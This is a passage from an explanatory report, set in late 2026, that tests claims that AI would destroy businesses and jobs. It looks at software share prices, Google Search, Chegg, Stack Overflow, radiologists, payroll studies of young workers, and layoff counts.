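The seat argument depends on AI reducing the number of office workers, so an investor who doubts that it will has little reason to fear that AI will reduce seat revenue. Layoffs with other causes also reduce that revenue, though. Paul Wick, chief investment officer at Seligman Investments, told Struta (2026) that job cuts at large corporations were already a problem for software companies. He saw no real sign that corporations had replaced large vendors' software with programs they had written with AI.

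Companies have good reasons to keep paying for business software. An article in INSEAD Knowledge argues that they buy it largely to transfer risk. If a company builds its own payroll system and it leaks employees' data, the company has no vendor to sue and must fix the fault alone. AI also can't easily replace products that depend on private data, legal compliance or a large network of users.

### Weaknesses that predated AI

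The software index was already falling before the plugins appeared. In February it was about 25 per cent below its October 2025 peak, and only part of that drop came after 28 January.

Struta described two older problems. Software companies had grown by about 30 per cent a year in 2021 and 2022, when the pandemic moved office work online, but growth then dropped sharply, hit a low in early 2025 and barely recovered. The other problem was that IT departments were putting much of their extra money into AI, so software companies lost some growth even though AI wasn't replacing any of their products.

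The other problem was that software companies pay employees with many new shares, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the profits. The quarterly total of this stock pay has more than doubled since 2019. Salesforce spent heavily on buying back its shares, but the number in circulation hardly fell. Orlando Bravo, whose firm Thoma Bravo buys software companies, called some of them "unbuyable" for this reason.

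Both problems would have lowered share prices even without AI. In May 2026 the investment firm Activant tracked 77 software companies and found that the median one was worth 3.6 times its expected revenue for the next year, 60 per cent below the long-term average. Activant's *Software is Dead?!* (2026) argues that investors were pricing in heavy disruption from AI. But investors pay far more for a dollar of revenue growing at 30 per cent a year than for one growing at 10 per cent, so AI can't explain the whole discount.

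### How to read a 26 per cent fall

In theory, a share price reflects all the profits investors expect a company to make, with distant profits counting for less. A fall of 26 per cent can therefore result from very different beliefs about those profits.

| What investors might expect | Why the share is worth £74 |
| --- | --- |
| A 26% chance that AI ruins the company, and otherwise no change | 0.74 × £100 |
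| A certain cut of 26% in every future year's profit | £100 − £26 |
| Profits that grow by 4.6% a year for ever instead of 6%, if investors want a return of 10% | (0.10 − 0.06) ÷ (0.10 − 0.046) × £100 |

Headlines about the death of software fit the top row best, but even in that row investors think the company will probably be fine. The price alone can't show which of these beliefs investors hold, and most of them probably hold a mixture.

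This also makes a sell-off hard to prove wrong. If investors saw a 26 per cent chance of ruin and the company survives, they may still have judged the odds correctly, just as a dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 26 per cent chance of rain.

Reversing a percentage fall takes a larger percentage rise. A share that falls from £100 to £74 loses 26 per cent, but it has to rise by 35 per cent to reach £100 again (100 ÷ 74 = 1.35). On 6 October the software index stood at its highest since November 2025, so it had gained at least 35 per cent from its April low.

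Jose links the recovery to higher profit forecasts. At the end of March analysts expected the sector's profits to grow by 13.8 per cent in 2026, and by October they expected 20.6 per cent. For a company that earned £100 in 2025, that means a profit of £120.60 instead of £113.80, or 6 per cent more, which explains only a small part of the 35 per cent rise. Most of the rise must have come from investors becoming more optimistic about later years or accepting a lower return for the same risk. The earlier fall also reflected a change of mood about the future.

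The index also hid large differences between companies. Shares in the security companies CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had more than doubled in 2026, although security companies were among those hit in February. Jonathan Ho, an analyst at William Blair, said in MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) that investors used to see the industry as "threatened" by AI and now considered it essential for using AI safely. Some of the companies most exposed to the seat argument had not recovered. Salesforce was still down by about a fifth for the year in late August.

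### The second slide

Moadel (2026) reported in *Enterprise Software Stocks Fall as AI Financing Worries Spread* that software shares fell ten days after the 6 October high because investors had begun to worry about who would pay for all the new AI data centres.

On 29 October, shares in ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT departments and other office services, fell by 19 per cent. The company had forecast 18.5 per cent growth in revenue under contract for the next twelve months, down from 21 per cent. It attributed part of the slowdown to customers renewing early. Moadel (2026) noted in *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target* that a fund of software shares lost 5 per cent that morning, while the wider market lost 0.5 per cent. Comparing a sector with the market is a simple way to check whether bad news concerns the sector.

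The result is different for 20 November, when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies of every kind, fell by 3.7 per cent. By then it was more than 10 per cent below its own peak, also reached on 6 October (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*). Some of the autumn fall in software was therefore part of a general market fall.

Three days earlier, Salesforce shares had fallen 9.45 per cent in a day, although the company had published no results. AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026) reports two explanations from market observers: a series of technology failures had made investors worry that criminals could use AI against software companies, and fund managers were selling software shares to raise money for Anthropic's first share sale. Silverman's *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack* adds a report of layoffs and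 a cyberattack involving the company. ServiceNow shares were down 42.8 per cent for the year by 20 November. With so many causes, nobody can say how much of that loss reflects the threat from AI.

### Salesforce's results in December

Salesforce is the best single test of the software claim, because it is large, charges per user and appears in most versions of the story. On 2 December it reported quarterly revenue of $11.63 billion, up 13 per cent on a year earlier, but its shares fell by more than 10 per cent in evening trading. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, attributes the drop to a forecast of only 8 to 10 per cent revenue growth in the next quarter.

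Much of this apparent slowdown comes from an acquisition. Salesforce bought the data company Informatica in November 2025, and Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) puts Informatica's contribution to the quarter at $470 million. Without it, revenue would have grown by about 8 per cent. From the next quarter, Informatica will be in most of the previous year's figures too, so it will no longer inflate year-on-year growth. The underlying business was growing at 8 or 9 per cent before the forecast and will continue at about that rate if the forecast is right.

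The middle of Salesforce's forecast range was also only about 1 per cent below the $12.34 billion analysts had expected. The company expected exchange rates to cost it $50 million, which would explain two-fifths of the gap. By the close on 3 December the shares had recovered half of the evening's loss and were down 4.93 per cent.

Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, called its seats "durable". Growth of 8 per cent fits that, but it could also come from higher prices on fewer seats, and a regular count of seats would be more informative. Agentforce, Salesforce's own product for AI agents, had reached $1.5 billion in annual recurring revenue by August, according to Henriques. That is about 3 per cent of the $46 billion Salesforce expects in revenue this year, so AI products could not yet make up for a serious loss of seats.

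Salesforce shares slipped again before trading opened on 4 December. AktienCheck's *Kein Ende der Software-Sorgen* (2026) connected this with a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was almost 20 per cent short of its internal revenue target. Investors had sold Salesforce in February because AI looked good enough to threaten its business, and some were now apparently selling because AI sales looked weak. Both fears can be reasonable, since Salesforce competes with AI companies and also hopes to sell AI, but they make its share price a poor guide to whether AI is replacing its products.

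### Early or wrong?

In November, technology analyst Chris Selland defended the idea behind "SaaSpocalypse Now", an essay he had written in May. *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It's Not Wrong* (Selland, 2026) argues that investors were too early and picked the wrong target. It separates software that one person uses alone, such as a word processor or slide editor, from software that runs a process across a whole company. One employee can decide to write a report in Claude instead of Microsoft Word. Replacing Salesforce or Workday requires many people to agree, so Selland expects those products to lose ground one task at a time.

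Selland warns that "mistaking a slow decline for no decline is a classic disruption error". As with Thomson Reuters, a year of growing sales can't show whether AI will eventually hurt these companies, and Selland gives no date for the losses. But his distinction can be tested. If he is right, Microsoft and Adobe should lose revenue from individual users' software well before Salesforce or Workday lose large customers. He describes himself as an enthusiastic customer of Anthropic, and much of his argument comes from his own daily use of Claude.

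Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Jose that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres will be ready and AI coding could become a bigger threat. The Phoenix Architecture's *SaaS Isn’t Dead. Sameness Is* (2026) reports a July 2026 Gartner estimate that AI agents could put up to $234 billion of business software spending at risk by 2030, about a fifth of the total. Some of that spending may never move, just as some jobs exposed to AI may never be lost. Gartner's record on a similar forecast about search engines is another reason for caution.

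### Google Search

In December 2022 The New York Times reported that ChatGPT had led Google's management to declare a "code red". The same month Paul Buchheit, who created Gmail, wrote that Google "may be only a year or two away from total disruption". He reasoned that AI would replace the search results page, where Google shows its ads, so Google would damage its main business even if it built an excellent AI of its own.

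Google's revenue from search advertising rose from $162 billion in 2022 to $175 billion in 2023, $198 billion in 2024 and about $225 billion in 2025, an increase of 38 per cent in three years. It was still growing when Buchheit's two years ended.

Revenue can rise while use falls if advertisers pay more for each click, so the number of searches matters too. Gartner predicted in February 2024 that search engine volume would fall by 25 per cent by 2026 because of chatbots. Google does not publish regular counts, but the research firm SparkToro estimated from a panel of people's devices that Google searches grew by almost 22 per cent in 2024. If 2023 is the starting point, searches would have had to fall by 38 per cent from their 2024 level for Gartner to be right (75 ÷ 122 = 0.62). Google said that people used Search more in the last quarter of 2025 than ever before. This is Google's own claim,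 but a fall of more than a third would have been hard to hide from advertisers.

Investors also feared that AI would hurt Google's search business. In May 2025 the Apple executive Eddy Cue testified in court that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen in April for the first time. Shares in Alphabet, which owns Google, lost more than 7 per cent that day. Google replied that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Alphabet's shares had roughly doubled by the end of the year.

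Buchheit was right that AI answers would push aside the list of links, but he underestimated how well Google could provide them itself. Since May 2024 Google has shown AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many results, and it later added AI Mode, which works like a chatbot. People could therefore get AI answers without leaving Google. Many of the questions that moved to ChatGPT had probably never earned Google much, because advertisers pay for searches such as "car insurance" and have little interest in questions such as "why is the sky blue".

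AI still threatens Google's search business. Selland points out that search revenue was slowing in Alphabet's results for the third quarter of 2026, and that Google says searches in AI Mode earn significantly less than ordinary ones. If AI Mode searches earned half as much and made up a fifth of all searches, average revenue per search would be 10 per cent lower, and Google would need 11 per cent more searches to earn the same. More than a billion people use AI, so Google's share of the questions people ask computers has surely fallen, even if the number it answers has grown.

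### The websites that Google used to send readers to

Google kept its users partly by answering questions that other websites used to answer. Visits from Google Search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38 per cent in the United States, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat in the Reuters Institute's report on news trends for 2026.

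That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of AI. The United States held a presidential election in November 2024, so people searched for news unusually often in the first of the two months. But the Pew Research Center found direct signs that people click less when Google shows an AI summary. It tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, and they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to a Google page with an AI summary, compared with 15 per cent of visits to a page without one. This may be partly because Google shows summaries mostly for simple questions, which people are less likely to research further. Even so, the two sets of figures together make it likely that AI summaries take a substantial number of readers away from publishers.

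How much revenue a publisher loses when search visits fall depends on how it earns money and how readers reach it. A newspaper whose subscribers open its app each morning may lose very little, while a site that is funded by advertising and answers questions such as how to remove a wine stain could lose most of its income.

### Chegg

Chegg charged students a monthly fee, usually $15 to $20, for worked answers to homework questions. On 1 May 2023 its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that ChatGPT was affecting the number of new customers. Chegg's shares fell 48 per cent the next day, and it became the standard example of a company that AI was destroying.

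| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $767 million | $716 million | $618 million | $377 million |
| Subscribers in the second quarter | 5.3 million | 4.8 million | 4.4 million | 2.6 million |

Chegg was in trouble before ChatGPT existed. Its shares rose above $110 in early 2021, when students were studying at home, then lost almost half their value on one day that November after the company reported weak demand and falling college enrolment. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, the shares had lost about three-quarters of their peak value. Revenue also fell slightly in 2022. A chart of the share price from its peak to about $1 in 2025 therefore includes a large fall that AI did not cause.

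The later losses are much harder to explain without AI. Chegg's subscriber numbers fell by 17 per cent in the two years to mid-2024, then by 41 per cent in a single year. In between, chatbots became far better at mathematics and science, and Google introduced AI Overviews. Chegg had relied on students finding its pages through Google. It sued Google in February 2025, saying that visits from non-subscribers were 49 per cent lower in January than a year earlier. In October 2025 it cut 45 per cent of its staff and blamed both AI and the loss of traffic from Google. Chegg had an interest in blaming Google, but its subscriber numbers also dropped suddenly.

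All four steps of the displacement claim came true for Chegg: AI could answer the questions, students switched, Chegg depended on those students, and most of the damage came within three years. Investors halved its share price in May 2023 and still seem to have underestimated the damage, because the shares went on to lose most of their remaining value. But trusting a sell-off would have been a mistake in April 2026, when software shares were about to rise by 35 per cent.

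### Stack Overflow

Programmers ask technical questions on Stack Overflow, and other programmers answer them for free. Users posted roughly 100,000 new questions in November 2022 and fewer than 4,000 in December 2025. Counts vary a little because moderators later delete some questions, but the fall is well over 90 per cent in all of them.

The number of new questions on the forum had been falling since a peak in the mid-2010s, apart from a rise early in the pandemic, and many users complained that moderators closed beginners' questions too harshly. People are also less likely to need to ask a new question when the archive already holds more than 20 million.

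In a 2024 article in *PNAS Nexus*, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs tried to separate ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow from the site's older decline. They compared it with similar forums in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25 per cent relative to the other forums. Strict moderators and a full archive can't easily explain why the gap opened at that time. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that AI itself caused a product to lose users, although it covers only the first six months of the collapse.

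Stack Overflow's business has survived, although the headline "AI killed Stack Overflow" is close to the truth about its public forum. Sherwood News reported in January 2026 that the company had annual revenue of about $115 million and had cut its losses sharply. Stack Overflow sells companies a private version of the forum for their own staff and licenses its archive to AI developers, including OpenAI and Google. The archive may lose value as it ages, though, because programmers are adding very little to it.

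### What the products that shrank had in common

| Product | What people came for | What it takes to leave | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chegg | An answer to a set question | Cancelling a monthly payment | Revenue down 51%, 2022–2025 |
| Stack Overflow's forum | An answer to a technical question | Nothing | New questions down over 90%, 2022–2025 |
| News sites' visits from Google | Often one fact | Nothing | Down a third in a year |
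| Google Search | Answers, but also shops, places and particular sites | Changing a habit or a default setting | Revenue up 38%, 2022–2025 |
| Salesforce | Records and procedures that a whole company shares | Moving the data and retraining staff | Revenue up about 32% in the three years to January 2026 |

The products that shrank mostly sold or gave away written answers, which chatbots also produce. A student could try ChatGPT on a homework problem, see whether the answer looked right and cancel Chegg that evening without anyone's permission. Salesforce is harder to replace because its customers also pay for stored data, access rules and a vendor they can hold responsible, and a sales manager who prefers Claude can't move the company's records alone.

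People can leave Google in seconds, so ease of leaving can't be the whole explanation. Unlike Chegg and the publishers, Google controls how people reach it. It owns the Chrome browser and the Android phone system, and pays Apple to make it the default search engine in Safari. That gave Google time to build its own AI and show it to people who weren't yet in the habit of going elsewhere. Chegg also built an AI tutor, but it depended on Google to send students to its site.

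A product's age and how well it was doing before ChatGPT seem to matter less than one might expect. Chegg and Stack Overflow were both already weakening, but growth in business software was slowing too, and its sales have held up.

Five cases are a small sample, and people remember them because something dramatic happened or failed to happen. An explanation that fits them in hindsight should be tested on a case whose result is still unknown. Software for individual users is a good test because people can leave it almost as easily as they can leave Chegg, but its makers, like Google, already have their customers' attention and can add AI themselves. Adobe, which makes such software for editing images and documents, reports its results on 9 December 2026.

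## What happened to the jobs AI was said to destroy

Researchers test claims that AI will destroy jobs against payroll records, surveys and official statistics. By December 2026, these sources all showed that AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States, but they gave conflicting evidence on whether it was making it harder for young people to get a first office job.

### Radiologists

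Geoffrey Hinton, whose research laid much of the groundwork for modern AI, made the best-known claim of this kind at a Toronto conference in 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, according to Inside Story. He compared them to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

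When the ten years ended in 2026, the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10 per cent, according to the health economist Christoph Herpfer, cited in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay rose 9 per cent in a year to reach $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology posts, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent, to 400, in about nine years, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

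The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton speak in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction about image analysis has held up fairly well, since AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, according to Knowable Magazine. The advice to stop training radiologists was bad, because they often train for five or six years after medical school. A hospital that stopped taking trainees in 2016 would have had no new radiologists from about 2022, during a shortage.

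Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis. According to The Decoder, he told The New York Times that he had been right about the direction, but that AI was making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" instead of replacing them. That is a generous reading of his own words, because telling people to stop training as radiologists is a claim about the whole job, not only image analysis.

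Even where AI could read scans, payment rules and radiologists' other duties kept it from replacing them. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so hospitals can't simply switch to software. Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures.

Doctors also order more scans now, partly because Americans are getting older and partly because AI has made imaging cheaper and faster. Radiology caseloads rose 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. Jeff Chang, a former radiologist, says his company's AI tools save close to an hour a shift. In a ten-hour shift, that would let a radiologist read about 11 per cent more scans (10 ÷ 9), less than half the increase in caseloads.

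Radiologists' jobs are unusually well protected, though, by licensing laws and insurers' payment rules. Copywriters, for example, have neither protection. Radiology shows that AI can match people at a job's best-known task without reducing employment, but it is weak evidence about jobs without such protections.

### Few layoffs, but few openings

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4 per cent. This can happen because the government counts jobs and unemployed people in separate surveys, and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Monthly job figures are too erratic for a single one to reveal much about AI.

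Layoffs were rare by historical standards. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites official figures showing that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1 per cent of everyone on their payrolls. In early November the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefit was 195,000 a week, the lowest on record. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, these claims should be among the first figures to rise.

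Hiring was weak too, and economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market. It suits people who already have jobs and hurts those looking for their first. According to the World Economic Forum (2026), LinkedIn found that worldwide hiring was nearly 20 per cent below its pre-pandemic level, and put this down mainly to economic uncertainty and changes in monetary policy.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

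The strongest evidence that AI has something to do with weak hiring comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, using ratings of how far a language model could take over their tasks.

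Total employment in these firms grew by about 6 per cent after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths by June 2026 and risen by 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 per cent. Older workers in exposed jobs had no comparable shortfall.

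A gap of this size need not show up in national figures. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the sample, and 57 per cent of them had exposed jobs in 2022. The missing jobs are therefore at most about 1.2 per cent of the total (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21).

Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. Among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, the rate of leaving or losing those jobs fell from its level before 2022, at least as much as it did among young workers in less exposed jobs. This fits the start of the sequence Axios described, in which managers stop creating posts before they replace anyone.

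Brynjolfsson and colleagues are careful not to say that AI caused the gap, and they tested several other explanations.

America's Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates tend to be those with little exposure to AI, such as construction. Allowing for this sensitivity changed the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make things, so the test could miss an effect on office work.

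Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic in 2020 and then fell back. It rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs and has since fallen by 30. The first 13 points of that fall undid the boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its level in 2018 and 2019.

**Education** weakens the case that AI caused the gap more than any other explanation. Many occupations exposed to AI employ a lot of graduates, and comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap from 18 points to 9. The smaller figure is better if graduates are struggling for a reason unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is replacing the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring to a job, this comparison removes part of AI's real effect, and the larger figure is better.

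The best sign that AI plays a part is that employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to AI rather than get help with them. Anthropic measures this by classifying conversations with Claude. An occupation one standard deviation higher on this measure had about 10 per cent lower growth in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Rising interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

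The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only 2.2 points between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The ADP records show 13.2 points over a comparable period, but ADP's clients tend to be large firms, and the sample has too many people in exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that the two sources differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. The figure of 19 per cent is therefore probably too high for the country as a whole.

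### Why other studies find smaller effects

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a 2025 paper by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that chatbots had almost no effect on workers in Denmark. It linked surveys of 25,000 people in 11 exposed occupations, including journalists, accountants and software developers, to official records of their pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with non-users before and after chatbots arrived. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, but neither their earnings nor their hours changed noticeably, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

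The Danish and American results conflict less than they appear to. Humlum and Vestergaard studied people who had jobs, whereas the American gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer people. They also compared users with non-users, so their method could miss a loss that affected everyone in an occupation equally. Their surveys ended in 2024, when AI could do far less work on its own than it can now.

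Lambert and Schindler, whose work Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss, used job postings and online career profiles. They found that much of the link between exposure to AI and weak junior hiring disappeared once they accounted for working from home. Remote work is a plausible explanation because beginners are harder to train over video calls, and people can do many exposed jobs from home. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with payroll records, exposure still predicted less junior hiring. The results may differ partly because one team identified junior staff by role and the other by age.

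Official records offer some support for the payroll findings. A 2026 Census Bureau study by Tucker found that fewer young people were starting jobs in exposed industries, and that interest rates explained little of the decline. Another 2026 study, by Hyman and colleagues, found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. If this finding is confirmed, employers there have begun laying people off as well as hiring fewer.

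The most reassuring figure about young people is The Economist's finding that the gap between unemployment among 20- to 24-year-olds and the overall rate was close to its lowest in decades. Low youth unemployment shows that young people are finding work, but not necessarily the work they trained for. A law graduate who can't find a job at a law firm and works in a restaurant counts as employed. In the ADP records, young people's employment fell by only 2 per cent overall, because growth in jobs less exposed to AI made up for most of the loss.

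### The Challenger count

Most headlines about AI layoffs rely on a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. The firm adds up the job cuts employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, the most for any November since 2022, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). Employers attributed 28 per cent of these cuts to AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

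*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts from January to November 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025. But total announced cuts, for any reason, were 41 per cent lower than in the same months of 2025.

More than half of that 41 per cent fall came from the government, which announced huge job cuts in 2025 and 92 per cent fewer in 2026. Outside government, announced cuts fell by a little under a quarter. AI's share of the total therefore rose partly because other kinds of cuts became rarer, though the number that employers blamed on AI also more than doubled.

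These numbers look very different beside all American layoffs, most of which no company announces.

| January to November 2026 | Number | Share that employers publicly blamed on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced job cuts | 692,510 | 21% |
| All layoffs, at September's rate of 1.6 million a month | About 17.6 million | 0.8% |

The true share could be higher than 0.8 per cent, because a small firm that replaces its bookkeeper with software doesn't announce it publicly. It could also be lower, because announced cuts are plans that may take years to carry out. In November, for example, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it intends to cut the workforce that makes and delivers its products by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. None of the figures includes jobs that employers decided not to fill, where the payroll records suggest AI has had the most effect.

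A few companies can also change the monthly total sharply. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, more than 16 times October's number. There were fewer than 9,000 in August, September and October together, based on the total to July in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). AI did not improve enough at office work in a month to explain the November jump, so neither that jump nor the low numbers before it are a reliable sign of a trend.

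### AI washing

The Challenger count records what employers say, which gives a misleading picture if they use AI as an excuse. AI washing of layoffs means giving AI as the reason for job cuts that have other causes. It is hard to detect because "AI" in an announcement can refer to at least four situations:

- Software now does the work.
- Managers expect that software will soon do the work.
- The company needs the money for its spending on AI.
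- The company is cutting costs for some other reason, and AI sounds better.

AI has already replaced workers only in the first of these cases, and the last is the only one that counts as AI washing in the strict sense. When a company closes one team to pay for AI engineers in another, AI has caused the layoffs even if it can't do any of the dismissed workers' tasks. An expert interviewed by CFO Brew thought many of the 2026 layoffs were of this kind.

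Executives have an obvious motive to mention AI. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told CFO Brew that "it's the kind of thing investors want to hear". By blaming AI instead of weak sales, a company appears modern and efficient without admitting to a problem. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analysis firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that she saw no sign in the data that AI was replacing workers en masse. Some firms may also have sincerely overestimated what AI could do. Smith reports, though only from anecdotes, that organisations which tried to replace many of their software engineers had to rehire a lot of them.

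Some evidence does suggest that AI is displacing workers. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that publishes the count, said that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI and tying it to "long-term plans for how the work gets done". A plan that specifies the work to be automated is more believable than a general reference to efficiency. Some employers also have reason to keep quiet about AI, because a union or customers would object. And AI washing can't explain the shortfall among young workers, since companies rarely announce decisions not to hire.

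AI washing is probably common, but nobody has measured how common. Researchers could check whether companies that blamed AI for job cuts in 2025 had, a year later, refilled the posts, moved them abroad or left them empty. Only companies that left the posts empty and still produced as much as before would be good examples of AI replacing workers.

### What workers themselves report

Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, asked workers instead of relying on employers' explanations. His *ChatGPT said you’d lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed Americans in the summer of 2026, in which about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Roughly 6 per cent had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 per cent had received a promotion they linked to AI. Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised that so few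 had lost jobs. Workers expect much worse: Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that workers put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 per cent on average.

Yet 3 per cent of the roughly 160 million people on American payrolls would be nearly 5 million lost jobs, more than 20 times the 214,218 cuts that employers have publicly blamed on AI since 2023. Part of the difference must come from layoffs that nobody announced. But workers often can't know why they lost a job, and in any survey a few people misread a question or click the wrong answer. The 3 per cent figure is based on only about 38 people's answers, so such mistakes could account for much of it.

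Dixon surveyed only people with jobs, and so missed anyone who had lost one to AI and was still looking for another. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* covers some of that group. Of 139 Americans who had lost a job in the year to summer 2025, 13 per cent thought AI had played a part, with a margin of error of about 10 points. If 13 per cent of unemployed people had lost their jobs to AI, including them would raise Dixon's figure only from 3 per cent to about 3.4 per cent, because one worker in 25 is unemployed.

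### Jobs that AI has created

The Economist estimated in September 2026 that AI had created about a million American jobs, against roughly 200,000 layoffs attributed to it since mid-2023. It counted about 320,000 jobs in five industries that build and equip data centres, the number beyond what general trends in construction and manufacturing would predict. It also counted about 730,000 in professions close to AI, such as software development and data science, the amount by which their growth exceeded that of professional jobs overall.

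The estimate attributes nearly all of this extra growth to AI, although The Economist concedes that factories and electricity grid upgrades also contributed. Separate figures make an estimate of this size plausible. LinkedIn counted roughly 640,000 new AI-specific jobs between 2023 and 2025, and Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, put the total number of AI jobs at about a million.

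The comparison with 200,000 layoffs is unfair, however, because The Economist measured jobs created as growth above the trend, but counted jobs lost only when employers had announced cuts and blamed them on AI. By its own figures, employment since January 2023 had fallen by about 10 per cent in customer service and 15 per cent among secretaries and administrative assistants. Those occupations employed at least 5 million Americans, so the falls come to more than half a million jobs. AI did not cause all of these losses, since the number of secretaries has been shrinking for decades, but it did not cause all the growth among electricians either. A consistent measure might still show that AI created more jobs than it destroyed, but not five times as many.

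Some occupations that people expected AI to shrink have grown. Employment of paralegals, who do much of a law firm's routine document work, rose by about 11 per cent between 2023 and 2025, compared with 2.5 per cent for all jobs. An earlier article in The Economist put the growth at 21 per cent over three years. The LessWrong post *Fact checking an AI optimist article in The Economist* criticised that article for giving no baseline, seeming to pick occupations that suited its case and using some unreliable data. The newer article, which gives the 11 per cent figure, does include a baseline, but the gap between the two figures is a reason to be cautious about both. The evidence is stronger for software developers, whose share of the American labour force is close to its highest ever and rising, according to figures cited by Smith.

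### Goldman Sachs expects the layoffs later

In a forecast for 2027 reported by Lichtenberg, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs expect one more year of low hiring and low firing before AI begins to displace more people. One of them, Joseph Briggs, estimates that up to 9 per cent of workers could lose their jobs during the transition to AI.

They expect a recession to bring the change forward. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover afterwards, rather than declining steadily as machines improved. A profitable firm can put off an unpleasant reorganisation, but when sales collapse it has to dismiss people anyway, and it may then find that software can do their work.

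The history is persuasive about routine work, but a forecast based on it is hard to check. Goldman expects no recession in 2027, and until one comes, its economists can say that the layoffs are still to come. When one does come, layoffs will rise whether or not AI is involved. The useful evidence will come when employers start hiring again. If Goldman is right, they will refill the jobs less exposed to AI and leave many of the more exposed ones empty.

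Nine per cent comes to about 14 million people, or 1.4 million a year if the transition takes ten years. American employers lay off more people than that in an ordinary month. The people affected could still suffer badly, because a clerk whose occupation is shrinking can't find the same job at another firm.

The political writer Richard Hanania doubts that the layoffs are coming at all. He lists reasons why managers might keep staff whose work AI could do, such as wanting people to boss around or someone to share the blame when things go wrong. These motives probably slow layoffs, but they would protect fewer jobs in a recession, when a manager's own job may depend on cutting costs.

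### Which claims have failed so far

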